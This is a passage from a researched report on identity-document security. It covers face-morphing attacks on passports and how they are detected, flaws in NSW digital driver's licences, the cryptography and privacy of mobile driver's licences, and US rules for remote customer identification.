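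NIST measures this weakness as the share of morphs that a program matches to both contributors, at a threshold where it wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, five leading developers greatly reduced how often their software failed to recognise people in ordinary photographs, but its vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. This is probably because the developers trained the software to recognise a face despite changes in age and lighting, and a morph looks like another such change. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also solve the morphing problem.

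### Morphed portraits outside the laboratory

In 2018 an activist from the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a government office in Berlin. Her photograph was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women* reports that the office approved her application and she received an official German passport. She said that officials never mentioned fraud.

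The case shows that a passport office accepted a morph from a member of the public. Vice does not report that anyone tried to cross a border with the passport, so the case does not show whether a guard or a gate would have let the second person through. The German Interior Ministry called it a one-off and argued that it did not undermine the integrity of German passports, because nobody had manipulated photographs systematically.

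The Berlin passport is not the only known case. Ngan and Grother cite a 2022 conference talk on morphing cases in Slovenia. They write that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases were discovered during ordinary border and immigration work, which uncovers a morph only when something else about the traveller raises suspicion.

A genuine document also has legal effects that are hard to undo. Vice describes an earlier project by the Czech art group Ztohoven, in which 12 members merged their identity-card pictures in 2010 and began living as one another. The group's spokesman said the state took eight years to cancel a marriage that took place during the project.

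### How well officers compare faces

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even in unaltered photographs, so a passport officer who compares an applicant with the submitted photograph may not notice a blend. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students approached them one by one. For each student, the officer saw a photograph for ten seconds and decided whether it showed that student, which it did about half the time.

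The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones (about 57 of roughly 400). The test was easier than the real job because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to choose each "impostor" from 17 students of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a closer match.

Experience made no difference, although some of the passport staff had done the work for more than 20 years. In a standard test of face matching, the officers averaged 79.2% and the general public 81.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so they have little opportunity to improve. Individuals differed greatly, and some made no errors. The researchers therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces.

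A morphed passport photograph is harder to detect than a photograph of a stranger because it resembles the person presenting it. *Humans Vs. Algorithms* compares the error rates of people and software on morphed passport photographs in a simulated border control, and argues that border guards need help from computers.

*Man vs Machine* (2026), from the EU-funded EINSTEIN Consortium, describes a study of 572 people, including border guards, document examiners and students. When participants saw a document portrait beside a trusted live photograph, border guards were right 64.7% of the time and face comparison experts 72.6%, against 50% for guessing. Participants did worse with the document portrait alone. The most senior document examiners scored about 8 percentage points higher than the most junior.

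Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* summarises a study presented by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended portraits as photos of the fraudster. Explaining morphing attacks to them improved the result by only 10%. Robertson, like White and colleagues, favours selecting people with a natural talent for the task.

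### Detection with one photograph or two

Software can look for morphs in two ways. A single-image detector examines only the suspect portrait for traces of blending, such as odd texture around the irises, nostrils or lips. A differential detector compares the portrait with a trusted photograph of the person presenting the document, usually taken at a border gate, and checks for differences that blending would cause.

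One differential method, demorphing, tries to remove the live traveller's face from the passport portrait. The resulting image still looks like the traveller if the portrait is genuine, but should look like the other contributor if it is a morph, which could give investigators a picture of the accomplice. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation of morph detectors, now includes a separate demorphing test.

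Early morph detectors were weak. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when allowed one false alarm per 100 genuine portraits. The best differential detector missed 16% or less, but only when allowed ten false alarms per 100.

The exception among the single-image detectors came from the University of Bologna. It missed only 5% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, but the university's own technique had produced those morphs. Detectors had more trouble with printed photographs that an office had scanned. Most classified nearly all of them as morphs, including the genuine ones, which matters for countries that take applications by post.

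Ngan and Grother also found in 2025 that single-image detectors can work well on morphs from a tool they were trained on, but are often very poor on unfamiliar kinds. Differential detectors are more consistent because they compare identities and depend less on the traces a particular tool leaves.

Generative models cause the most difficulty for single-image detection. Older techniques that align and blend facial features tend to leave visible flaws. Researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems* say that morphs from deep-learning models more often have inconsistencies spread across the whole picture, which people find hard to see. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told a May 2026 workshop that morphs from diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are the hardest to detect. A team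 in Ljubljana has had some success training detectors on simulated traces of morphing, so that the software does not learn to recognize only one tool's morphs.

NIST has added morphs from two diffusion-based methods to its tests. In results Ngan presented in May 2026, a leading differential detector caught roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm per 100 genuine portraits. *Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Similarity Score Patterns* (2025) reports better figures for another differential method, with equal error rates of 4% or less on academic collections that included deep-learning morphs. NIST's figure is probably a better guide to practice, because NIST tests on images developers have never seen.

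If 100,000 travellers pass through an airport's gates and ten of them carry morphed passports, a detector with NIST's 72% detection rate would flag about seven of the ten, along with 1,000 honest travellers. If border guards then judged the flagged portraits by eye, with 64.7% accuracy on both morphed and genuine portraits, they would clear two or three of the seven morphs and wrongly suspect about 350 of the honest travellers. Ngan suggested that agencies first run detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

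A second inspection is more useful if officers gather new evidence. Ngan and Grother advise them to take a fresh, high-quality photograph and compare three pairs: the passport portrait with the gate photograph, the passport portrait with the fresh photograph, and the gate photograph with the fresh one. The last pair should match best. If the passport is recent but its portrait scores far below the usual range for two photographs of the same person, even against the fresh photograph, the portrait may be a morph. Officers can also look for a missing scar or mole, or a difference in the ears.

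Fingerprints are stronger evidence where the passport has them and the border can read them. The issuing office normally takes them from the applicant in person, so they match only one of the two people whose faces were morphed.

### Photographs the applicant never handles

A differential detector compares the portrait with a trusted photograph, which border gates can take but many passport offices do not have. The issuing country has already signed the portrait by the time the passport reaches a gate. If an office took its own photograph of each applicant, it could put that photograph in the passport instead of the submitted one.

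Since 1 May 2025, Germany has required photographs for passports and identity cards to be taken at the office or by a certified photographer. The German government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives morphing as the reason for the law, which ended the practice of applicants bringing their own photographs. heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that machines in the offices charge €6 and that more than 3,200 photography businesses had registered before the change. Local authorities could still accept paper photographs in exceptional cases until the end of July 2025.

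The photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud service and gives the applicant a printed code. According to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2025), the applicant hands this code to the authority, which downloads the picture. The applicant never has the file, so they can't replace it with a morph.

The scheme now depends on the photographers. A dishonest photographer, or a criminal who took over a photographer's account, could upload a morph. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that digital photographs alone are not enough and that morphing remains a major challenge. Fraunhofer IGD develops morph detectors, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the weakness exists. Photographs taken at the office under staff supervision avoid it. The reform also does not affect existing passports, so a ten-year passport issued with a morphed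 photograph in April 2025 remains usable until 2035.

Some countries already photograph every applicant in person, and Ngan and Grother suggest that border gates could skip morph detection for those countries' passports to reduce false alarms. For countries that don't, they list less protective alternatives, including photo booths that send pictures straight to the passport agency and secure phone apps that resist injected images. A booth also has to detect someone holding up a screen with a morph on it. The EU project EINSTEIN has built a demonstration system for online passport renewal that checks the submitted portrait for manipulation.

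An agency that accepts applicants' own photographs can still combine several checks. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing the new portrait with the applicant's earlier passport photographs and searching for matches among other people's. If both contributors to a morph already have passports, the search may return two different people, each with a high but reduced score. If the checks all flag the picture, the agency can require the applicant to come in for a photograph. Early results suggest that the search works best for renewals, when the agency already has a picture of the applicant.

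### False birth certificates and other supporting papers

Supervised photography secures the portrait, but the name, date of birth and nationality come from other papers. If a man applies with a forged birth certificate, the office photographs his real face, takes his real fingerprints and signs them together with a false name. The passport then matches only him. Morph detectors find nothing because the portrait is not a morph, and the chip, the face comparison and the fingerprints all confirm that the passport is his. The signature shows only what the issuer believed, and a phone licence issued from the same record would repeat the error.

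A birth certificate is a weak basis for issuing a passport because it has no portrait of the adult who presents it, so the wrong person can use even a genuine one. If a passport office accepts scans of supporting papers, a forger needs only a convincing image, as with banks that accept photographs of documents, but here the forger gets a genuine passport.

Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks* reports that panelists at an event of the EU research project iMARS agreed that other identity documents need the same protection against forgery and morphing as passports. Otherwise, false information in a document from an office with weaker security can end up in a passport.

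A passport office can also rely less on a paper birth certificate by checking the civil register for the birth. This exposes an invented person, but not an applicant who uses a real person's record. A face search can help if the applicant already has a passport in another name, and a name search can help if the real person has a passport with a different face. If neither has ever held a passport, both searches find nothing, and the office has to use other means, such as an interview or a witness who knows the applicant, to establish whether the record is the applicant's own.

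## Mobile driver's licences

The Australian state of New South Wales began offering driver's licences on phones in 2019. In May 2022 Noah Farmer, a researcher at the security company Dvuln, showed that he could change the name and photograph on his own phone licence. About 4 million people, more than half the state's drivers, were using phone licences at the time, according to Brookes in *Hacker holes found in NSW digital licence*.

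Forged NSW digital licences displayed false details inside the genuine government app. Service NSW's *Licence checkers and the NSW Digital Driver Licence*, the state's guide for bars and shops, tells staff to look for an animated logo, a hologram that moves when the phone tilts, and a watermark that matches the photograph. The app draws these on the screen, so they don't show that the details beside them are true. iTnews' *NSW digital driver's licences 'easily forgeable'* reports that the app never compared the licence on the phone with the state's database. Refreshing the licence produced a new QR code and time but left the false name and photograph in place. A venue that scanned the code received only a name and whether the holder was under 18, so it could not confirm the photograph.

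Service NSW replied that Farmer had changed only his own licence and that a police scan would still show the true record. That addresses traffic stops, but a bartender can't query the police system. It is unclear how often people exploited the flaw. Farmer pointed to social media posts about teenagers using altered licences to drink, but such posts are weak evidence.

A mobile driver's licence checked by eye is only an image on a screen, even if the image is animated. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) call this use a "flash pass" and tell North American issuers to design their apps so that nobody takes the screen for proof. Fraudulent flash passes are easy to make, and a shop that accepts flash passes has no reason to buy a reader.

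New South Wales is replacing its digital driver licence. Service NSW's *Get early access to the Digital Driver Licence upgrade* (July 2026) describes a first release in Western Sydney and the Blue Mountains, with the rest of the state to follow later in the year. Holders of the new licence approve each request for their details, and the checker's app verifies what they send. The old licence still works, so a forger can keep imitating it.

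### A list of salted hashes

ISO/IEC 18013-5 (ISO, 2021), the standard for driver's licences on phones, relies on signed data. A mobile driver's licence (mDL) under this standard consists of separate fields, such as the holder's family name, date of birth, portrait and driving privileges. For each field, the issuer generates a random number, called a salt, and hashes the field and the salt together. It then signs the list of hashes together with validity dates and a public key that belongs to the holder's phone. The phone stores the fields, the salts and the signed data.

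A mobile driver's licence carries a signed list of hashes, one for each field, so the phone can send some fields and withhold the rest, which is called selective disclosure. A passport chip has a signed list too, but each hash covers a whole file, so reading the date of birth also reveals the name and document number.

Suppose Lara wants to show a bar that she is over 21. To keep the numbers small, her licence has only two fields, her birth year, 1998, and the answer to whether she is over 21, which the state records as 1 for yes. A toy hash adds the salt to the field and keeps the last digit:

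| Field | Value | Salt | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1998 | 64 | 2062 | 2 |
| Over 21 | 1 | 46 | 47 | 7 |

The list of hashes is 27, as in the passport example, so the state's signature with the same toy key is again 3.

At the bar, Lara's phone sends the age field, its salt, the list of hashes and the signature. The reader checks the signature as it would for a passport, then adds 1 and 46, keeps the last digit, 7, and finds it in the list. The list also contains the hash of her birth year, 2, but the reader can't work out the year without the salt, because any birth year gives a hash of 2 with the right salt. Without salts, a bar could hash every date in the past 100 years, about 36,500 of them, and see which one matched.

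A nineteen-year-old's licence has 0 in the age field. If they change it to 1, the hash no longer matches. With a toy hash that outputs a single digit, they could find another salt that gives the original hash, but a real hash prevents this.

The state signs answers to age questions in advance, such as whether the holder is 21 or older. AAMVA notes that ISO deliberately ruled out having the phone work out the answer from the date of birth, because a bar would then have to trust the phone. Someone who turned 21 yesterday may still carry a "no" until the app fetches an update, but a signed "yes" never becomes false. States don't have to include every age. If a bar asks whether a thirty-year-old is 21 or older and the licence has signed answers only for 18 and 25, the phone sends the "yes" for 25.

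Besides Lara's age group, the bar receives the validity dates, the name of the state and the phone's public key, and it will normally ask for her portrait. According to AAMVA, the standard requires the phone to send the portrait if the verifier asks for it and the holder releases anything else, so Lara can withhold it only by stopping the transaction. The bar has a good reason to ask, because without the portrait it would know only that the licence on this phone belongs to an adult.

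### The key in the phone

If the reader checked only the state's signature, a copy of Lara's data would pass on anyone's phone. The public key in the signed list prevents this, because the matching private key stays in the security hardware of her own phone. A transaction at the bar runs as follows:

1. Lara taps her phone on the reader or shows it a QR code, which gives the reader a one-time public key.
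2. The reader answers with a one-time public key of its own, and the two devices use them to agree on encryption keys.
3. The reader sends its request. The app shows Lara which fields the bar wants and whether it intends to keep them, and she approves with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The phone sends the fields, along with an answer that it computes from its private key and the record of this session.
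5. The reader checks the answer against the public key in the signed list.

The one-time keys act as the fresh challenge, like the random number in a passport's active authentication. Neither device needs an internet connection during the transaction.

According to *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026), the phone can answer the reader either by signing the session or by computing a code from a secret they share. The shared secret has the same privacy advantage as chip authentication in passports, since it leaves the reader with no lasting proof that Lara was there.

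The cryptography takes almost no time. Fujie and Suzuki (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats*, timed issuing a credential with 20 fields, presenting five of them and checking the issuer's signature. The whole sequence took 0.265 milliseconds on a cloud server, excluding the phone's response and the radio link.

### Presenting a licence to a website

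NIST's *Verifiable Digital Credential Presentment* expects online use of mobile driver's licences to become more common than use in person. A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 18013-7, covers online use. The licence and its signature are the same as in person, but the request travels over the internet. Under the May 2025 edition (ISO, 2025), a website can make the request through the Digital Credentials API, an interface built into the browser. Chrome and Safari already support it.

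The main danger online is a false website that passes on a real one's request. Suppose Lara visits a site that imitates her bank. The site's owner starts an application at the real bank in her name and forwards the bank's request for a licence to Lara, who approves it. To prevent this, the phone's answer covers a random number from the request and the address of the website that Lara's browser is showing. The real bank rejects the answer because it covers the imitator's address instead of the bank's own. This check does not stop a holder who helps the fraudster.

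Methods that don't use the browser interface give weaker protection. If a website opens the wallet app through an ordinary link or a QR code, the phone may be unable to identify the site that displayed the link or code. NIST describes the new browser interface partly as a way to make transfers between devices resistant to phishing.

AAMVA lists three competing protocols in the current specification and a fourth in preparation, and recommends that states first consider the one built for the browser interface. Another uses OpenID4VP, a general protocol for presenting credentials, but in a draft version incompatible with the final one. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) argues that OpenID4VP revives a variant of an insecure login method that web developers abandoned years ago. The objection is weaker for an mDL if the website checks the phone's response, because a thief who intercepts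 the response can't reuse it in another session. The cost of supporting several protocols is a more immediate problem for banks and wallet makers, and NIST reports that the OpenID Foundation is setting up a group to merge the protocols.

When a licence is presented online, the verifier also cannot see who is holding the phone. ISO (2024) notes that the 2021 standard leaves the verifier to match the data to the person presenting it. A bartender can compare the photo with the customer's face, but a website has to ask for a live picture, which brings back the need for liveness checks and the risk of injection attacks, or rely on the phone having checked its user. AAMVA says work is under way on "pre-matched" transactions, in which the verifier receives confirmation that the right person is present without having to compare faces.

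### How verifiers get the states' public keys

As with passports, verifiers need each issuer's genuine public key. The standard solves this with a single signed list of issuers' certificates, which verifiers download in advance. The list's publisher confirms that each issuer is genuine and manages its keys securely.

In North America, AAMVA publishes this list through its Digital Trust Service. It sets minimum requirements for participating states and can remove a state's key if the state stops meeting them. A state that runs two separate mDL systems normally needs a different root key for each, so that AAMVA can remove one key without disabling the other system. Banks and shops get all the participating states' keys from one place, which is much easier than collecting passport certificates, but they depend on AAMVA's judgment about which issuers are genuine.

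The list doesn't yet cover other continents. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, is building its own trust service, and AAMVA has begun talks with it and with a European counterpart.

### Enrolment with a card and a selfie

A forger who can't sign a licence may try to get a state to sign one for them. According to NIST, states commonly issue mDLs remotely. The applicant uses their physical licence and a selfie, and the state matches the selfie to its own record. Some states check the card from a photograph. AAMVA's standard refusal codes cover a blurred card, a front that doesn't match the back, and a selfie that doesn't match the portrait on the card.

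A licence for an invented person would fail at this stage, however good the picture, because the state has no matching record. OnlyFake's images would therefore be of little use unless they copied a real driver's details, and the forger would then also have to produce a live face that matched the state's photograph of that driver. Nearly all the security comes from this comparison. AAMVA requires a face or other biometric check against the state's records, plus something the applicant has or knows, and the two must be independent. It counts the physical licence as something the applicant has, but a photograph of a licence is poor evidence of having it.

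NIST's draft rules for issuers likewise call for a live face, an automated comparison and a check for presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *NIST shifts focus from mobile drivers license technology to adoption* reports that Bill Fisher, an engineer at NIST, said while arguing for mDLs that generative AI had already overtaken some biometric tools less than ten years old. Weak face checks are a reason to adopt mDLs, but they also make it less safe to enrol for one remotely.

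Successful fraud at enrolment gains a forger more than a false picture that passes at one bank. The forger gets a genuine licence, with a valid signature and a key in their own phone, and every verifier will accept it. But the state records which phones it enrols, so it can cancel that licence everywhere, which no bank can do for a picture. AAMVA also recommends notifying the driver by letter, email or another device, which would alert many victims.

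States can avoid much of the risk by enrolling people in person, but applicants must then visit an office. *Building Assurance in the mDL Ecosystem*, from NIST's mDL project, proposes a compromise in which the state would include in the signed data how it had checked the applicant. A bank could then accept a remotely enrolled licence for a small account and require one with stronger checks for a large loan. Neither method helps if the state's record is false, and AAMVA expects fraudsters to respond to mDLs by trying harder to get false identities into those records.

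### Stolen and borrowed phones

A thief who steals a locked phone can't use the licence on it, because the app has to confirm the user's identity before it releases data, but knowing the passcode may be enough to pass that check. In person, the portrait would probably expose the thief, but a website that doesn't compare faces would accept the licence. The owner can ask the state to delete the licence remotely, but the deletion takes effect only once the phone connects to a network.

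Families also share phones, and AAMVA describes both several people's licences on one device and a child's licence on both parents' phones. If the app accepts any fingerprint that unlocks the phone, anyone with a registered fingerprint can present every licence on it. AAMVA therefore tells issuers to decide which arrangements they will support and to prevent people from accessing licences they have no legal right to.

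Lending is harder to prevent, because the holder cooperates. A 22-year-old might lend an unlocked phone to a 19-year-old sibling. If the bar asks for the portrait, the bartender may notice the mismatch, though even the passport officers tested in Sydney missed some. If the bar protects customers' privacy by asking only whether the holder is over 21, every check succeeds. Online, the younger sibling doesn't need to borrow the phone, since the older one can approve a request from anywhere, as in a relay attack on a passport chip.

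### Revocation and the plastic card

A plastic licence may not expire until years after a state cancels it. A mobile licence is legally valid for as long as a plastic one, but the signature on it can expire much sooner. AAMVA recommends that the signature last no more than 30 days, after which the phone must fetch a new one. If a state cancels a licence two days after signing it and the phone stays offline, a reader that checks only the signature will accept the licence for up to 28 more days.

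The state can shorten the time a cancelled licence remains usable by sending an instruction to the phone, if it is connected, or by publishing a list of cancelled licences for verifiers to check. NIST points to a design called Token Status List, which ISO plans to reference in the next edition of its standard. Each licence has a numbered position in a long list, and the value there shows whether the licence is still valid. At one bit each, a million licences take up 125 kilobytes, so a shop can download the whole list and look up a licence without the state learning whose it is.

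States can also cancel part of a mobile licence. A driver who loses the right to drive still needs to prove their name and age, and AAMVA tells issuers to treat the right to drive and proof of identity separately. An officer who confiscates a plastic licence takes away both.

AAMVA requires states to keep offering plastic cards, because few places have readers and phones run out of power. At a bar, the plastic card is a reasonable alternative, since the bartender can inspect it. Online, the usual alternative is a photograph of the card, which leaves the same loophole that chip passports have.

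### Privacy objections

Even when a driver reveals only her age group, two bars could compare data and find that they had the same customer, because her phone sends the same distinctive signature, hashes and public key each time. In *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, Slamanig (2025) calls protection against such matching "unlinkability", and distinguishes protection against verifiers (here, the bars), against the licence issuer, and against both working together.

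One reply is to use each signed list only once. The state gives the phone a batch of licences with the same fields but different salts, keys and signatures. Someone who presents a licence twice a day would use 60 in 30 days. For 8 million people, the state would have to issue 480 million a month, which would take one server about 35 hours at Fujie and Suzuki's 0.265 milliseconds each. States would need longer in practice because they keep their signing keys in slower, specially protected hardware, but the work would still be feasible.

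Single-use licences don't protect against a state that cooperates with the verifiers, because the state knows which signature it gave to whom. AAMVA tells states to keep the public keys that identify each phone until a year after the phone stops holding the licence. States have good reasons to keep them, such as investigating fraud, but police who obtained a bar's records could then ask the state to name the customers.

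The issuer could also learn of each check directly through "server retrieval", which ISO's 2021 standard allows. The phone gives the verifier a token, which the verifier uses to fetch the data from the state. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes the phone in this mode as only enabling the transaction. The state would see when and where people used their licences. AAMVA's guidelines prohibit server retrieval and require that only the holder can access the phone's record of past transactions. These rules apply only to issuers that choose to follow the guidelines, so they are weaker than a technical barrier.

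Some wallet companies require customers to open an account with them before they can hold a mobile licence. AAMVA allows this as long as people can get a plastic card without an account, and advises states to find out what data the company collects and whether it can delete a licence on its own.

Cryptography does least to answer the objection that easier identity checks will become more common. Few websites demand a scan of a driver's licence today, partly because customers dislike sending one. If proving one's age or name takes a single tap, many more may ask. Supporters reply that people already upload photographs of their licences, which reveal far more and which careless companies can leak. That argument is strong where a check would happen anyway, but it doesn't apply to a site that would otherwise have asked for nothing. Selective disclosure limits what each verifier learns but doesn't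 limit how many verifiers ask. AAMVA concedes that neither the holder nor the state has technical control over data once a verifier has it, and recommends legal limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example uses the numbers from chip authentication, where the starting numbers were 5 and 23, the private key was 6 and the public key was 8. The phone can prove that it knows the private key without sending it:

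1. The phone picks a random number, 9, raises 5 to the ninth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 11.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone multiplies the challenge by its private key and adds its random number, which gives 27. Powers of 5 repeat after 22 steps here, so it subtracts 22 and sends 5.
4. The verifier raises 5 to the fifth power and gets the remainder 20. It also multiplies 11 by the cube of the public key, 8, and again gets the remainder 20, so the proof is valid.

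The reply doesn't reveal the private key because the verifier doesn't know the 9. The verifier also can't use the exchange as evidence to anyone else, because it could have chosen the 3 and the 5 itself and worked backwards to the 11. An impostor without the key has to guess the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size.

An "anonymous credential" extends this to a longer statement. Lara's phone would prove that it has a state's valid signature on a licence whose age field is "yes", without showing the signature, the other hashes or the phone's public key. Two visits would then look unrelated, even if the bars and the state compared their records. Slamanig traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985 and practical designs to the early 2000s, and says it is still not widely deployed, partly because such methods are hard to fit into existing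 systems. Speed is not the main obstacle. A review that Fujie and Suzuki cite found that proofs of one common type, BBS+, are about 140 bytes long and take about 12 milliseconds to check.

The proofs would help most on websites that need only an age. At a bar that asks for the portrait, Lara's face identifies her even if the proof hides her signature. Online, her network address might identify her too. Anonymity also makes abuse harder to detect. If one adult's phone answered age checks for a thousand teenagers, no website could tell that the answers came from the same licence, unless the designers limited how often a phone can answer.

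### Adoption in the United States

By March 2026, 20 states and one territory offered mDLs, according to government figures in Will (2026), *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification*. About 71.5 million people could get one, and 8 million, roughly one in nine, had done so. McConvey (2026) reports in *US mDL ecosystem grows as states add wallets, TSA support* that more states have launched them since.

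Airports were among the first places to accept mobile driver's licences (mDLs). At a security checkpoint, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reader checks the signature and receives the traveller's details, and the traveller can be compared with the portrait in person. Few settings suit the technology better, since one agency runs all the readers and an officer is always present. In October 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a rule that lets states apply for a waiver so that federal agencies can accept their mDLs under the REAL ID rules. Kimery (2026) reports in *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks* that banks may use mDLs too.

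On 22 September 2026 Login.gov, the shared sign-in service for US government websites, began accepting mDLs widely. The General Services Administration, which runs it, presented the change partly as a defence against AI-generated deepfakes and counterfeit documents. Users no longer have to photograph a document or type in an address, and they can preview the details before sharing them, according to Login.gov's notice *New ID type*. FedScoop reported in *Login.gov looks to accept mobile driver’s licenses in ‘near future’* that Login.gov's head of engineering had said in 2025 that the licences count as "superior evidence", the top grade in NIST's scheme.

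The change could reach many people because the government is also pushing agencies to adopt Login.gov, as Robles (2026) notes in *Login.gov is now accepting mobile driver’s licenses*. For now, the service accepts only licences in Google Wallet and Samsung Wallet, though it says it is adding others. Applicants can also still send a photograph of a document instead of using an mDL.

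## Rules for remote customer checks in the United States and Europe

A bank that opens accounts online usually checks the applicant in five steps. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software or a clerk looks for signs of forgery. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number from the picture. The applicant takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. A liveness check, such as a request to turn the head, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Finally, the bank compares the details with outside records, such as those of a credit agency.

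Suppose a thief has Lara's name, address, date of birth and licence number from a data leak, and makes a picture of her licence with his own face on it:

| Step | Result for the forged licence |
|---|---|
| Document photograph | May expose the forgery |
| Data extraction | Reads Lara's details correctly |
| Selfie comparison | Matches the thief's face to his own portrait |
| Liveness check | Finds a live person |
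| Database lookup | Finds a real person with these details |

Four of the five steps work as designed and make the bank more confident in a false application. The lookup would stop an application in an invented name, which is why leaked details of real people are valuable to forgers. It would stop this thief only if it included the state's own photograph of Lara, and most lookups compare only text. NIST adds a notice to an address that the service has confirmed, which could alert Lara, but she may read it only after the thief has used the account.

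The thief could instead send a picture of Lara's real licence and falsify the selfie. The document check would then find no forgery, so the bank would depend on the face comparison and the liveness check. Rules for remote checks therefore have to cover false faces as well as false documents.

### What a US bank has to establish

American banks follow the Customer Identification Program rule, which dates from 2003 and implements Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, according to Mondaq's *Agencies Permit Banks and Credit Unions to Obtain Customer TINs*. A bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For a US customer, the identification number must be a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number, according to an order published by the Federal Deposit Insurance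 Corporation (FDIC).

Since 2025, banks have been able to get that number from a third party instead of asking the customer. This saves honest applicants from typing it into a phone, but it may also make fraud slightly easier for a thief who has someone's other details but not the number.

The rule lets a bank verify customers from documents, from records such as credit files, or from both. It doesn't require a photograph of anything or set a maximum error rate. Banks may generally rely on a government-issued document, but they must consider any signs of fraud it shows. A good forgery shows none, so a bank can accept one and still comply with the rule.

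In June 2026 the Treasury and the banking agencies proposed extending customer identification requirements to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value (Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026)).

In November 2024 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the alert on deepfake fraud that Das and colleagues cite, following a rise in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes that began in 2023. Only some of the warning signs in the alert concern the picture itself, such as a portrait that doesn't fit the customer's stated age or that turns up in an online gallery of generated faces. Others are an applicant who uses a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, a device whose location doesn't fit the documents, and a new account that quickly sends large sums to gambling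 sites or cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can notice the last of these only after it has opened the account, so the list partly allows for forgeries that get through.

### NIST's levels and grades

NIST's guidelines are much more specific than the bank rule, but they are written for federal agencies and the companies that prove identities for them. Banks can follow them voluntarily. The guidelines define three levels of assurance:

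| Level | Where the check takes place | Attacks it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely or on site | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, leaked personal data |
| 2 | Remotely or on site | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and tricks played on the applicant |
| 3 | On site, with a trained agent and a biometric | Also advanced forgery |

No remote check reaches level 3, the only level NIST expects to protect against advanced forgery. NIST doesn't draw an exact line between basic and advanced forgery, and image generators make the line harder to draw by letting beginners make convincing pictures. A service at level 2 may therefore face forgeries that would have counted as advanced when most designers of such services were trained.

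NIST grades the identity evidence as well as the process. "Fair" evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity, as a bank or mobile network does. "Strong" evidence, such as an ordinary driver's licence, must also carry a facial image or other biometric, and a public body must regularly oversee the issuer. "Superior" evidence adds the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must have confirmed the person's physical existence in an attended enrolment.

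These grades apply to the document itself, and a photograph of it may be much weaker evidence. Fair or strong evidence needs physical or digital features that are difficult to reproduce, and NIST gives holograms and security printing as examples. A still picture keeps little of that protection, and it doesn't include the digital signature that qualifies a chip passport for the top grade.

Login.gov treats mobile driver's licences as superior evidence, although states commonly put them on phones remotely. The attended enrolment that superior evidence requires is presumably the driver's visit to get the plastic card.

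NIST allows a service to validate evidence by having trained staff inspect it, using software to examine an image of it, or checking the issuer's signature. The software must stay within the 10% error limits, and the service must look up the applicant's details whichever method it chooses.

The guidelines treat attacks on the camera separately. A remote service that compares faces automatically has to test for presentation attacks. It also has to guard against injection attacks by checking for signs that the pictures didn't come from a genuine camera and analysing them for signs of forgery. An on-site kiosk removes much of this problem, even without staff, because the service owns the camera. NIST recognises unattended kiosks as a separate type of identity proofing.

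### Mobile licences at the bank

On 8 September 2026, FinCEN and the staff of four banking agencies (the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the National Credit Union Administration) said that banks may use state-issued mobile licences to identify customers, in person or online. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* also covers other government-issued verifiable digital credentials.

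The statement neither changes the law nor creates new expectations. Banks don't have to accept mobile licences, and those that do keep several duties:

- The bank needs technology that can read the licence, and its own identification programme must allow this kind of evidence.
- The licence must be unexpired, show nationality or residence, and carry a photograph or similar safeguard.
- If the licence shows indications of fraud, the bank must consider them when it decides whether it knows the customer.
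- For a credential from a private company, the bank must make sure that the company authenticates people as carefully as the bank would.

The second condition limits selective disclosure, because a bank that relies on the licence as a document will need the portrait and the evidence of residence. The last condition could take considerable work, because a bank would have to examine how a technology company enrols its users.

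The statement removes a legal doubt that gave cautious banks a reason to wait, but it gives them no reason to stop accepting photographs, so forgers can still submit them.

### European rules from 2027

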